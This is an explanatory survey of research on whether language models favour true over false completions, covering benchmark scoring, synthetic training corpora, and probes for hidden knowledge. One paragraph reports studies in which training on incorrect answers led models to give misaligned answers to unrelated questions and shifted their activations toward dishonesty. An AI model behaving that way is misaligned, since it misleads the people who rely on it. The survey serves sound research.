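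Goel tested the score on two other benchmarks to see whether it only helped on questions designed to mislead. On COPA, which asks for the likelier cause or effect of an event, accuracy changed by between −1 and +4 points across seven models. On StoryCloze, which asks for the right ending to a short story, it rose by 5 to 9 points. So the correction is useful beyond TruthfulQA, but its success on TruthfulQA is not strong evidence that surprising answers are true. Another of Goel's rules shortlists the most likely answers and picks the one with the lowest prior. On TruthfulQA, this rule could score higher with a longer shortlist, even though a very long one makes the question almost irrelevant. The benchmark's true answers seem to be less predictable than its false ones even without the question.

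### Negated and impossible sentences

TruthfulQA's true and false answers differ in length, tone and wording as well as truth. Other researchers change a single word and hold nearly everything else fixed. In *What BERT is not*, Ettinger (2019) tested two sizes of BERT, an early Google model that fills in a blank in a sentence. Given "A robin is a ___", both gave "bird" a higher probability than "tree", and they favoured the true word for every noun in the test. When Ettinger changed the sentence to "A robin is not a ___", both still preferred "bird", and they favoured the false word every time.

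BERT had clearly learned that robins are birds, because it used that fact in the first sentence. But almost nobody writes that a robin is not a tree. Ettinger also tested negated sentences that people might actually say, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very ___", with the options "easy" and "difficult". The larger BERT preferred the true word in all of these sentences, and the smaller one in 87.5%. The test sets were small, with only 16 items in this second one, but the contrast is large. Ettinger suggests that BERT did better on the natural sentences because similar statements are more common in its training text.

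The design came from a 1983 study of human brain activity. People's brains also reacted within about 400 milliseconds to "bird" as the more expected word in both sentences. People can then judge that the second sentence is false. The probability a model gives to a single word may be closer to this early reaction than to the later judgement.

More recent models fail in a related way. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, compared sentences about possible events with sentences about impossible ones, using dozens of base models that included Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral NeMo. Each pair differed in one word, and the impossible version gave a lifeless object a role that only a person or animal could fill. The team also varied whether the event was typical and whether the word was related to the rest of the sentence. For "The cure for the disease was discovered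 by the ...", the comparisons and the range of scores across models on 154 such pairs were:

| Possible ending | Impossible ending | Possible sentence more likely |
|---|---|---|
| doctor (typical, related) | stamp (unrelated) | 95–100% |
| doctor (typical, related) | medication (related) | 86–98% |
| patient (atypical, related) | stamp (unrelated) | 87–99% |
| patient (atypical, related) | medication (related) | 69–79% |
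| guest (atypical, unrelated) | stamp (unrelated) | 68–85% |
| guest (atypical, unrelated) | medication (related) | 17–43% |

Every model scored below chance in the last row. Of the two, only the guest could discover a cure, but "medication" fits the topic. Scores on the same comparison in Mandarin ranged from 22% to 50%.

Larger models were no better on this comparison. Michaelov and colleagues tested ten sizes of Pythia, a family of models with public snapshots from throughout training. Scores on the other comparisons generally improved with training, but the models never rose above chance on the guest and medication type, and the larger ones, if anything, got worse. In a statistical analysis of all the English pairs, relatedness and typicality each affected the result after accounting for the other. Word frequency also had an effect, so the comparison doesn't isolate knowledge of what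 is possible. The study covers only one kind of impossibility. Michaelov and colleagues also note that some of the impossible sentences could be read figuratively, although human raters found them much less plausible than the possible ones.

### Small edits and unfaithful summaries

*Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models* (Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues, 2023) introduces FACTOR, a method for producing false sentences that could pass for real ones. FACTOR takes a sentence from a real document and has an OpenAI model write three false versions with small edits. In one original sentence, a judge becomes Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu in 1985, and a false version changes the year to 1987. The tested model receives all the text before that sentence and scores the four versions by average log-probability per token. It gets the item right only if the true version scores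 highest, so guessing would score 25%.

The researchers tested GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT models with up to 66 billion parameters, none of which had been trained on the documents. The best scores were 58% on Wikipedia, 68% on news and 56% on expert answers to specialist questions. Larger models generally did better. These results are better than they may look, because the true sentence must score higher than all three false ones to count as correct. When it doesn't, it can still score higher than up to two of them, so a score of 58% is compatible with a pair accuracy anywhere from 58% to 86%.

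The filtering also made the items harder. To remove clumsy writing, Muhlgay and colleagues discarded false versions that the smallest GPT-2 scored as much less likely than the original, but they kept any that it scored as more likely. In a manual check, about 98% of the remaining versions contradicted the original.

FACTOR also shows that one model can predict text better than another and still be worse at picking out facts. GPT-J-6B predicted Wikipedia text better than the much larger OPT-66B but scored lower on FACTOR. When people checked passages the two models had written, OPT-66B's were more factual. Ordinary prediction scores average over every word in a text, and most of those words have little to do with whether its claims are true.

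In summarisation, the correct information is in the prompt. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Large Language Models Through News Summarization* (Tam, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2022) introduces a benchmark called FIB that pairs each news article with a faithful summary and an unfaithful one. A summary counts as unfaithful if it contains anything a reader could not infer from the article, even if it is true, so FIB tests agreement with a source rather than truth about the world. On BBC articles with newly written summaries, BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, gave the faithful summary the higher score 72.4% of the time.

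On CNN and Daily Mail articles, where the unfaithful summaries consisted of sentences copied from the article, BLOOM chose the faithful summary only 9.6% of the time. (Copied sentences can mislead out of context, for example if a pronoun seems to refer to the wrong person.) The models also preferred copied summaries when Tam and colleagues compared faithful copied summaries with faithful human-written ones, so they were responding to the copying, whether or not the summary was accurate.

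FIB's scores already include a correction much like Goel's, which compares the summary's likelihood with and without the article. This removes the advantage of sentences that are likely in any context, but not of sentences copied from the article, because the article itself makes them likely.

### Facts that models rank correctly

On well-known facts, models nearly always choose the true completion over a false one. Monea, Peyrard and colleagues (2023), in *A Glitch in the Matrix?*, created Fakepedia, a set of false encyclopedia-style paragraphs, to test when models rely on a text over the facts they learned in training. They first checked that the models had learned the true facts. With no paragraph in the prompt, nine models from the Mistral, Zephyr, Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 series chose the true object over a false one in 92% to 100% of cases.

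Monea and colleagues also measured Llama2-7B's next-token probabilities without showing it any answer options, using prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in". The true object was the most likely next token for 95% of the facts in one version of the dataset and 90% in the other. This test is harder than a comparison with one chosen falsehood, because the true object has to outrank every other token in the model's vocabulary.

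Monea and colleagues started with 27,610 facts and kept only the 5,327 for which GPT2-XL ranked the true object first. They also picked false objects to which GPT2-XL gave an especially low probability. For TruthfulQA, Lin and colleagues did the opposite and kept questions that GPT-3 got wrong. Neither benchmark can measure how often models favour false answers to ordinary questions. Pairwise tests can also exaggerate a preference by counting a tiny difference in likelihood as much as a large one.

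The two groups of items differ in whether the true completion is also the more expected text. "Paris" is both true and expected after a sentence about where the Eiffel Tower is. In the tests that models fail, the false completion has some other advantage. It may be a popular misconception, a word that fits the topic, a sentence copied from the prompt or a shorter string. Models fail even on easy facts such as "a robin is not a tree", so difficulty is not the main difference. FACTOR's sentences fall between the two groups. They come from ordinary documents and their false versions are nearly identical in style, so neither version has much advantage apart from what the model has learned about the facts. Many of the facts are obscure, and models get a large share of them wrong.

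## Training models on mixtures of correct and incorrect text

When a model gives a false answer the highest probability, its training text may be the cause, but this is hard to check. *The Future of Facts* (2026) notes that even researchers with full access to a modern training corpus struggle to estimate how often a particular fact appears in it. Some researchers therefore write their own corpus and train models on it, so they know how often each true and false statement occurs.

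Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, studied mixtures of correct and incorrect mathematics. The main corpus has 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appears twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with an incorrect one in the same format. In one version of the corpus, the errors are random, so a step that should end in 2x + 15 might end in 2x + 11. In the other version, the incorrect solutions to each type of problem all use the same false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c. Krestnikov trained small language models, with 3.5 million to 86 million parameters, from scratch on each version.

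### Pair accuracy and aggregate share

Pair accuracy is the share of true/false pairs in which a model gives the true completion the higher score. It can be high even when the model doesn't favour the truth. Suppose a problem has one right solution and twelve possible wrong ones, and a model has learned only that half of all solutions are wrong. It gives the right solution a probability of 0.5 and each wrong one 0.5/12, or about 0.04. Pair accuracy is 100% because the right solution is more probable than each wrong one, although the model has only copied the frequencies in its training text.

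The aggregate share avoids this problem by adding up the probabilities of all the errors. In the example, it is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5), or 50%. A model that had memorised which error appeared with each problem would also score 50%, because it would give that error 0.5 and the other eleven 0. A score above 50% therefore means that the model gives the truth more probability than its frequency in the training text. The measure requires a complete list of possible errors, which Krestnikov has because a program generated them, with an average of 12 per problem.

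These are the results for the main corpus, averaged over four training runs:

| Parameters | Random errors: pair accuracy | Random errors: aggregate share | Consistent false rule: aggregate share | Same, with equal lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

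With random errors, the largest model gave the correct solutions 59.0% of the probability, 9 points more than their frequency in the corpus. Its pair accuracy was 37.4 points above chance, so that measure overstated the preference about fourfold. The loss on this corpus is lowest when a model matches the frequencies exactly, so training does not reward the extra 9 points.

The smaller models scored below 50%, but they didn't necessarily favour errors, because a model that can't reliably do the mathematics spreads probability over wrong strings it never saw. Krestnikov measured this effect by training models on a related corpus with no errors. The 86-million-parameter model gave correct answers 99.7% of the listed probability, while the 3.5-million-parameter model gave them 64.1%. In a separate corpus, where each problem had either a right or a wrong solution, the largest model gave correct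 answers 59.4%. The preference for correct answers appeared there from 12 million parameters upwards, so the size at which it begins depends on the corpus.

No model favoured correct solutions over those produced by the consistent false rules. Each rule gives one wrong solution per problem, so probability is not split among several wrong solutions and the comparison is fair. The shares fall slightly below 50% mainly because the wrong solutions are about half a character shorter on average, and raw likelihood tends to be higher for shorter strings. A popular misconception resembles these rules in one respect, since most people who repeat it give the same wrong answer.

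### The withdrawn compression claim

The paper's title refers to an explanation that Krestnikov no longer treats as established. Predicting text well is equivalent to compressing it, because a string with probability p can be encoded in about −log₂ p bits. One set of rules generates all the correct solutions, so a model can store them compactly, whereas it has to store random errors one by one. A consistent false rule is about as short as the true one, so on this account a model should favour neither. The account also predicts that models should favour the truth more strongly as the description of the false system gets longer.

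An early version of the paper supported this with an experiment in which several false rules competed, with one chosen at random for each problem in the corpus. Pair accuracy rose from 47.0% with one rule to 79.1% with two and 90.1% with ten. But when Krestnikov scored the same models by aggregate share, the figures were 47.9%, 47.8% and 38.7% for one, two and ten rules. Krestnikov withdrew the claim because the extra rules had divided the probability of the false answers without moving any of it to the true ones.

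A second experiment varied the length of a single false rule, which multiplied two numbers correctly and then added an offset from a table of 1 to 64 entries. With the 86-million-parameter models, the correct answer's share against the one wrong answer in the corpus rose from 55.6% to 71.8% as the table grew. Against every wrong answer the table could produce, it fell from 55.6% to 51.3%. A model that hasn't learned a long table spreads its probability over the possible offsets, which lowers the probability of the particular wrong answer in the corpus. Both experiments now serve as negative controls that show how large an effect the scoring method alone can create.

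The shortest table is an exception to the main finding. With a single entry, the rule adds the same number every time, so it is as consistent as a false rule can be. The truth still scored 55.6% at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million, with completion lengths matched, when it should have had no advantage. Unlike the rules in the main corpus, this rule corrupts only the first multiplication and leaves the later steps correct. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the difference.

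### Errors that a model can predict

A further experiment changed how easily a model could predict which error would appear. It used models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters and tested them on problems absent from training. In most conditions, the correct answer competed against the same list of about 17 wrong ones, and only the method of choosing the wrong answer for the corpus changed:

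| How the corpus chose the wrong answer | Aggregate share of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.5–56.8% |
| By a calculation on all the numbers, which no model learned | 53.2–56.1% |
| By the last digits of two or three numbers, which models partly learned | 47.6–49.2% |
| By the last digit of one number, which models could learn | 43.1–44.7% |
| By one false rule (scored against its single wrong answer) | 49.3–50.7% |

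Correct answers had an advantage when the errors were unpredictable, but not when the model could predict which error would appear. Models of these sizes trained on data without errors scored above 96%, so weak arithmetic alone can't explain much of the pattern unless the errors made arithmetic harder to learn.

The result doesn't show that models came to rank the false system's answer above the correct one, though that possibility remains open. A share below 50% could mean that the model had shifted towards the false system, or that it had become less sure of the right answer and spread probability over other wrong answers. Krestnikov kept only ratios of probabilities, which can't distinguish the two. The training problems also differed between conditions. In the 474-million-parameter model, even with the easily predicted errors, the correct answer still got 65.1% when scored against only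 the error that matched the false system in the corpus.

### How scattered errors affect the output

Pair accuracy is a poor measure of how much probability a model gives the true answer, but ranking matters when a program always outputs the most probable answer. Suppose a source picks at random from 100 possible answers 90% of the time and answers correctly the other 10%. A model that copies this source gives the right answer a probability of 0.109 and each wrong answer 0.009. Sampling from the model at temperature 1 produces the right answer about 11% of the time, while greedy decoding always produces it.

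*Transcendence* (2024) proves a general version of this result: a model trained on one noisy expert can outperform that expert at a low enough temperature. With several noisy experts, a low temperature works like a vote among them. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) notes that this holds only if the experts' errors are uncorrelated. If the experts all make the same mistake, lowering the temperature can make the model repeat it more often.

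Krestnikov's models show a similar difference. With greedy decoding, the largest model trained on random errors solved 52.8% of test problems, while the largest model trained on consistent errors solved 35.5%. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) reports a comparable result for models trained on their own answers to addition problems. The errors in those answers followed patterns and did more harm than random errors in a training set of similar accuracy.

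### Frequency and earlier training

Most of these experiments use correct and incorrect text in equal amounts. When Krestnikov made a consistent false rule more common than the correct one, the smallest model usually gave the false solution the higher score. It did so in 72% of pairs when 60% of the training solutions were false, and in 90% when 80% were. Pair accuracy is a fair measure here because each problem has only one false solution.

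Random errors have a weaker effect, even when they outnumber correct solutions. With four different errors for every correct solution, a model that copied frequencies would give correct solutions a 20% share. The 86-million-parameter model gave them 36.1%.

False text may take longer to change the answers of a model that has already learned the facts. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters on text about 52 well-known facts, each paired with one fixed false alternative, such as Marseille as the capital of France. The models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time when 10% of the new text was false, 27–33% when half was false, and 55% to about 64% when at least 90% was false. Roughly another 25–35% of outputs matched neither answer, so when true and false text were equally common, true answers were probably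 only a little more common than false ones. With entirely false text, the change appeared after about 100,000 tokens, a tiny amount compared with the original training data.

### Clues about the source

Krestnikov's correct and incorrect solutions look alike, so a model can't tell from the style of a text whether to expect an error. Text on the web offers more clues. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, suggest that models use these clues to group sources into "personas", clusters of writers with shared features. Encyclopedias and newspapers, for example, may share a formal style and also tend to be accurate. They hypothesize that a model infers from the prompt which kind of source it is continuing and answers truthfully or untruthfully to match.

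To test whether the training text must contain such a group, Joshi and colleagues trained small models on equations with four invented operators. Each operator had a true meaning and a false one, so applying it to 3 and 2 might give 5 or 1. Every equation began with the name of its source. In one corpus, some sources were nearly always truthful and others nearly always false. A model trained on this corpus was then given equations from new sources that used three of the operators, and had to predict how each source would use the fourth. It favoured the true meaning if the source had used the other three truthfully, and the false meaning if it hadn't.

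In another corpus, the original sources were each truthful about different operators. For the most truthful new source, the model now gave the false meaning of the fourth operator a higher probability than the true one, because the most similar original source was wrong about that operator. The training text included the true meaning of every operator, but no group of sources was reliable about all of them.

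The evidence from real language models is less clear. Joshi and colleagues trained Alpaca, a 2023 assistant model, on true answers to most of the TruthfulQA questions. It then answered 74% of the remaining questions truthfully, up from 39%. When they trained it on false answers instead, the rate fell to 10%. The questions are unrelated, so the model can't have learned the new answers from the old ones. But it could have learned habits of wording, since the true answers in TruthfulQA often start with "No". On a separate set of misconceptions, training on true answers raised the rate only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, while training on false answers lowered it to 31%.

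The same team trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to predict whether Alpaca's answer would be true before Alpaca produced it. The probe reached at most about 70% accuracy. Always predicting "false" would have been about 61% accurate, because Alpaca answered falsely that often.

Besides style, the truth of nearby statements can be a clue to whether a statement is true. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suppose that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. They trained small models on pairs of facts that were either both correct or both random. Working out whether the first fact is correct helps a model predict the second. When there are many possible answers, this reduces the loss by up to one bit per pair if half the pairs are correct,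 but by only about 0.08 bits if 99% are.

Even when 99% of the pairs were correct, the models learned to use the truth of the first fact as a clue to the second. They memorised the facts within 1,000 training batches, and then gave the correct second fact a probability close to 1 whether the first was true or false. Only after about 7,500 batches did they lower that probability when the first fact was false. Llama-3-8B, which was trained on ordinary text, behaves similarly, and the correct answer was 4.55 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones. In the toy corpora, "true" means the most frequent answer for a subject, so a sufficiently common myth would count as true.

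A model can also come to favour a source because that source often agrees with others. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained LLaMA-2-7B on conflicting biographies of invented people. When newspaper-style and novel-style texts gave different details equally often, the model favoured the newspaper version in 63.9% of pairs. They then added other biographies that agreed with the novel-style texts nine times as often as with the newspaper-style ones. The model now favoured the novel version, even when the added biographies didn't cover the person in question. Because all the details were invented, the experiment shows only how a model comes to favour a source. That preference makes true answers more likely only if the favoured source is accurate.

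Training on false answers may also affect a model's behaviour beyond the facts in question. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that training on narrow sets of incorrect answers could activate internal persona features and lead to harmful behaviour in unrelated areas. In *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model on wrong mathematics answers. The share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% with the mildest errors to over 60% with the most obvious ones. The model's activations also shifted towards patterns associated with dishonesty and overconfidence. This fits the persona hypothesis, although the study mainly reports correlations.

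### From synthetic corpora to web text

Synthetic corpora let researchers change one property of the errors while keeping their frequency fixed, which nobody can do with web text. Invented facts also can't be worked out from one another, so a model can't pass a test of recall by reasoning. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) gives this as a reason for using made-up biographies, and cites evidence that small models store such facts in much the same way as large ones.

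The results don't show what mixture of errors the web contains. Wrong answers to an obscure question may vary like random errors, while a superstition is closer to a single false rule. The aggregate share is also hard to apply to ordinary text. Krestnikov replaced names in Wikipedia paragraphs with other names of the same type, which gave an average of 2,764 possible false versions. Even a model trained on the unaltered paragraphs gave the true version only 5.6% of the total probability of the listed versions. Replacing names consistently, so that every "France" became "Japan", left only one false version per paragraph. Models trained on an equal mix of original and altered text favoured the true version in 46–49% of pairs, much like the mathematics models.

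Real falsehoods also contradict other things people write. A false claim about a medicine may conflict with trial results, dosage instructions and textbooks, whereas a false rule in an invented corpus can be consistent with everything else in it. In one of Krestnikov's experiments, problems with a consistent false rule also included checks that drew on other areas of mathematics. The smallest model's pair accuracy rose from 47.2% to 70.9%. Krestnikov did not measure the aggregate share here, so some of the rise could come from the scoring method.

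## False answers from models that hold the right one

A false answer doesn't prove that a model failed to learn the true one. Llama-3.1-8B correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal in six attempts out of six, but answered "Arctic fox" when the prompt told it to be "truthful and meticulously accurate". *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) collects many errors of this kind, in which a model answers a question wrongly after one prompt and correctly after another. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model's internal activations carry much more information about the truth of its output than earlier work had recognized. If a model holds the right answer, it may need better prompting or decoding more than further training on facts.

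### Ranking answers from inside and outside

Gekhman and colleagues measure hidden knowledge by comparing scores based on a model's output probabilities with a score based on its internal activations. For each question, they take pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, and define K as the share of pairs in which a score ranks the correct answer higher. If the internal score gives a higher average K than every output-based score, they count the difference as hidden knowledge.

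The three output-based scores were likelihood, length-normalised likelihood, and P(True), the model's judgement of whether a candidate answer is true. The internal score came from a linear probe applied to the model's activations after the model had processed the question and a candidate answer.

The team tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, all post-trained to follow instructions, on roughly 1,700 questions about whom a person married, who wrote a book, which company made a product or which label represents a musician. The answers are hard to guess and usually unique. For each question, the team sampled 1,000 answers at temperature 1, added the greedy answer, and had another language model check each one against a reference answer. For 64% of questions, the samples did not include the reference answer, so the team added it to the candidates.

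They trained the probe on 2,000 other questions that the model answered correctly with greedy decoding. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one that the model had produced at a high temperature, so the probe had to learn to tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. If the wrong answers had come from questions that the model couldn't answer, the probe might have learned only to recognise unfamiliar questions.

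The probe gave a higher average K than every output-based score for all three models and all four types of question. P(True) was always the best output-based score, and the probe beat it by an average of 40% in relative terms, equivalent to a rise from 0.5 to 0.7. The lead was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, because P(True) did especially well on Llama.

One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma's scores for all six candidates were:

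| Candidate | Likelihood | Length-normalised | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | **3/8** | **2/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

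Two correct and four wrong candidates make eight pairs, and a tie counts as a failure. Only the probe ranks every pair correctly, although it gives even its top candidate less than a 50% chance of being right. A simpler explanation than hidden knowledge is that the probe learned only to prefer companies named in the question. The question contains the word "Volvo", so such a probe would also get a perfect K.

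A large lead in K produced only a small gain in correct answers. Greedy decoding was right on 21.2% of questions, averaged over the three models. Choosing the most likely of the sampled answers raised this to 22.3%, and choosing the one with the highest probe score, to 23.7%. A perfect selector would have reached 44.3%, so the models often sampled a right answer that the probe failed to choose. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that some of those right answers were guesses.

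### Right answers that a model never produces

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of all questions, the model never produced the reference answer, yet the probe ranked it above every wrong candidate. That share falls to 7.2% if we count only cases where the model also gave the reference answer a likelihood below 1%. If the model had sampled these answers, choosing by probe score would have raised accuracy from 23.7% to 32.0%.

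Luck could account for some of these cases, since a random ranking of only five candidates puts the right one first a fifth of the time. But the counts that Gekhman and colleagues give for the marriage questions work out to about 220 different candidates per question, and a random ranking would rarely put the right answer first in a list that long. A preference for likely answers can't explain the result either. The correct answer in the probe's training data was always the model's own greedy answer, so a probe that had learned to detect high likelihood would rank a never-sampled answer near the bottom.

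### Errors that appear when the prompt changes

In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues judge what a model knows by the answers it can produce. They gave the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two large sets of factual questions, with three worked examples in each prompt. For each question, they took one greedy answer and five samples at a temperature of 0.5, and counted the fact as known if all six matched the reference answer. About 66% of the TriviaQA questions and 31–35% of the Natural Questions ones met this standard. None of the six answers matched on about 30% of the TriviaQA questions and 60–64% of the Natural Questions ones, which the team counted as missing knowledge. On fewer than 6% of questions, some answers matched and others didn't.

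This test conflicts with the one based on probes, because a right answer that the model never produces counts as missing even if a probe would rank it first. Simhi and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a future version could use the model's internal activations.

They then asked the known questions again with a short introduction and only one worked example. Some introductions asked for accurate answers, some imitated a hesitant user, and some gave ordinary instructions to an assistant. One, which contained deliberate spelling mistakes, described two students, Alice and Bob, taking a hard test. Alice is smarter, but Bob answers the questions and only needs to pass.

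The models now got about 4–14% of the known questions wrong, and the kind of introduction made surprisingly little difference. On TriviaQA, Gemma's error rate was 4.0% when the prompt asked for truthful answers and 4.2% with Alice and Bob. The Alice and Bob errors are poor evidence of a failure to use knowledge, because a model that predicts what Bob would write has a reason to give a wrong answer. The errors that follow requests for accuracy are better evidence, because those requests give no such reason.

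The prompts also differed in the number of worked examples, and the drop from three to one may have caused some of the errors. A model can also pass the knowledge test without strongly favouring the right answer. If it gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.2, these become about 0.94 and 0.06 at a temperature of 0.5, so all five samples will be right about 74% of the time. A modest change in the prompt could then make the wrong answer the more likely one.

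### How certain the wrong answers are

If a change of prompt only tipped close decisions, the resulting errors should have low certainty. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, tested this with three measures of certainty:

- the probability of the answer's first token
- the gap between the two most probable first tokens
- semantic entropy, which measures how widely sampled answers are spread over different meanings

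The threshold for each measure was the one that best separated correct answers from errors on known facts. Between 10% and 40% of the errors were on the certain side of the threshold. *HACK* repeated the analysis with a wider range of everyday prompts and found that 9–43% of the errors were on that side.

One threshold for counting an answer from the base version of Mistral as "certain" was a first-token probability of just 0.5. The instruction-tuned version gives clearer cases, since about a fifth of its errors had a probability of 0.9 or higher. With the everyday prompts in *HACK*, base models got only 4–11% of questions about known facts wrong, so confident errors probably affected less than 5% of these questions.

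The confident errors don't appear to be random, because different prompts tend to produce them on the same questions. Simhi and colleagues measured this overlap by dividing the number of questions shared by two sets of errors by the number that appeared in at least one of them. For the base version of Mistral on Natural Questions, confident errors overlapped by 40.6%, compared with 13.6% for random sets of errors of the same size. The 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2 was about as certain of its errors as the 9-billion-parameter version.

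*HACK* sorts errors into four types by knowledge and certainty:

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer known** | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| **Right answer missing** | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

A misconception that a model has learned from its training text would usually count as an "uninformed guess", because the model repeats it confidently and never gives the right answer. The label can mislead, since such an answer isn't a guess in the ordinary sense. A filter that rejects low-certainty answers can catch low-certainty errors (right-hand column) but will miss high-certainty ones (left-hand column). In Simhi and colleagues' tests, filters based on certainty did well on errors overall but much worse on confident errors about known facts. Probes were more consistent across the two.

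The team checked that the division between known and missing facts was real by using steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations while it answers. They calculated the vector by subtracting the average activations for errors from the average for correct answers, separately for known and missing facts. Steering can't add a fact that the model never learned, so it should correct more errors on known facts. It corrected up to 22% of errors on known facts and less than 8% on missing ones.

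This confirms that the two groups differ, but adds little evidence that the models know the answers, because they had already answered the known questions correctly six times. Changing the introduction seems to correct more errors than steering does. Errors from different kinds of introduction overlapped by 29–47%. If the sets of errors are about equal in size, 36–55% of the errors that appear with one kind of introduction disappear with another.

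### When the answer is already in the output probabilities

A model's output can be wrong even when its probabilities contain nearly all the information a probe can find. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, 1,200 logic problems and asked whether each conclusion followed from its premises. The conclusion followed in half of the problems, but the model answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was 50%. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, even on forms of argument absent from the probe's training data.

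The researchers then looked at the scores the model computes for "YES" and "NO" before it answers. The difference between these scores separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887, without any probe. The model still answered "YES" every time because the difference was positive on every problem, averaging 4.6 standard deviations above zero. When the researchers moved the cut-off to a value fitted on other forms of argument, accuracy rose to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect.

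The probe's advantage over the score difference fell from 0.076 in the smallest model to 0.008 in one with 8 billion parameters. Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities.

A bad cut-off doesn't explain the gap in factual questions, however. Gekhman and colleagues' version of P(True) uses the same kind of comparison, between the tokens for "correct" and "incorrect", but K depends only on how this score ranks the answers. Moving the cut-off would not change K, and the probe still did better. The logic problems also supply all the necessary information in the prompt, while the factual questions require a model to recall it. The 8-billion-parameter result is therefore good evidence that a probe may add little when a model checks an argument, but weaker evidence about recall.

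Comparing a probe with the output scores helps diagnose an error. If the output scores rank answers well, a new cut-off may be enough to fix it. If only the probe ranks them well, the model's activations contain information that the output scores don't reflect. If neither does, the probe gives no evidence that the model computed the answer.

Villuri and colleagues found an example of this last case by asking Qwen3-0.6B where an ant would end up after a series of moves on a grid. With four to six moves, the AUROC was 0.538 for the output scores and 0.581 for the probe. With two or three moves, those figures rose to 0.587 and 0.704. The probe's signal was clear only when the task was easy enough for the model to partly solve.

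### What the probe itself can add

Researchers train probes on labels that record what people know, which may differ from what a model has learned. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) gives the example of a statement that the city of Bissau is in Congo. A person can check a map and label the statement false, but the model may never have learned where Bissau is. A probe trained on such labels may rely on anything that happens to correlate with them.

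Researchers tested several common probes on 16 open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters, using statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Some statements were about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", so no model could have learned whether they were true. The probes often confidently classified these as true or false, even though the researchers had added a procedure that let them abstain. The probes also did much worse on topics outside their training data, and in some settings they did worse than asking the model directly.

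Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad designed a probe with a third category, "neither", which was more accurate than common probes and transferred better to new topics. The comparison somewhat favours their probe, because they also trained it on statements about invented things, whereas they trained the common probes only on true and false statements. But the common probes transfer poorly between topics even without the invented statements.

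Gekhman and colleagues avoid part of this problem by training their probe mainly on facts the model gets right, and by ranking answers to the same question instead of judging isolated statements. But their training and test questions cover the same four relations, so the results don't show that the probe detects a general signal of truth.

A probe can also pick up features of the answer that have little to do with knowledge. When Villuri and colleagues asked models to write their own conclusions, the wrong ones were often fragments. For a 4-billion-parameter model, ten simple features of the text, such as length and completeness, predicted correctness with an AUROC of about 0.95–0.97, compared with 0.82–0.84 for probes. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* raises a related concern, that studies of truth in model activations often use unrealistic synthetic statements, so their results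 are hard to generalise to text that models write themselves.

Even in the controlled logic test, part of the probe's success came from the wording of the conclusions. With the premises removed, a probe still had an AUROC of 0.817, down from 0.962. For conclusions that keep the same words but reverse who does what to whom, removing the premises lowered the AUROC from 0.915 to 0.592, so there the probe was mostly detecting the result of a comparison with the premises.

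### Separating hidden knowledge from the probe's own

To stop the probe from memorising facts in the test, Gekhman and colleagues removed test questions from its training data. For marriages, they also made sure that nobody named in a training question was the answer to a test question, or the other way round. A linear probe trained this way has no direct way to learn whom a new person married. It could still learn a general rule, such as preferring a spouse whose name suggests the same country as the person's. Its answer would then come from applying that rule to the model's information about names.

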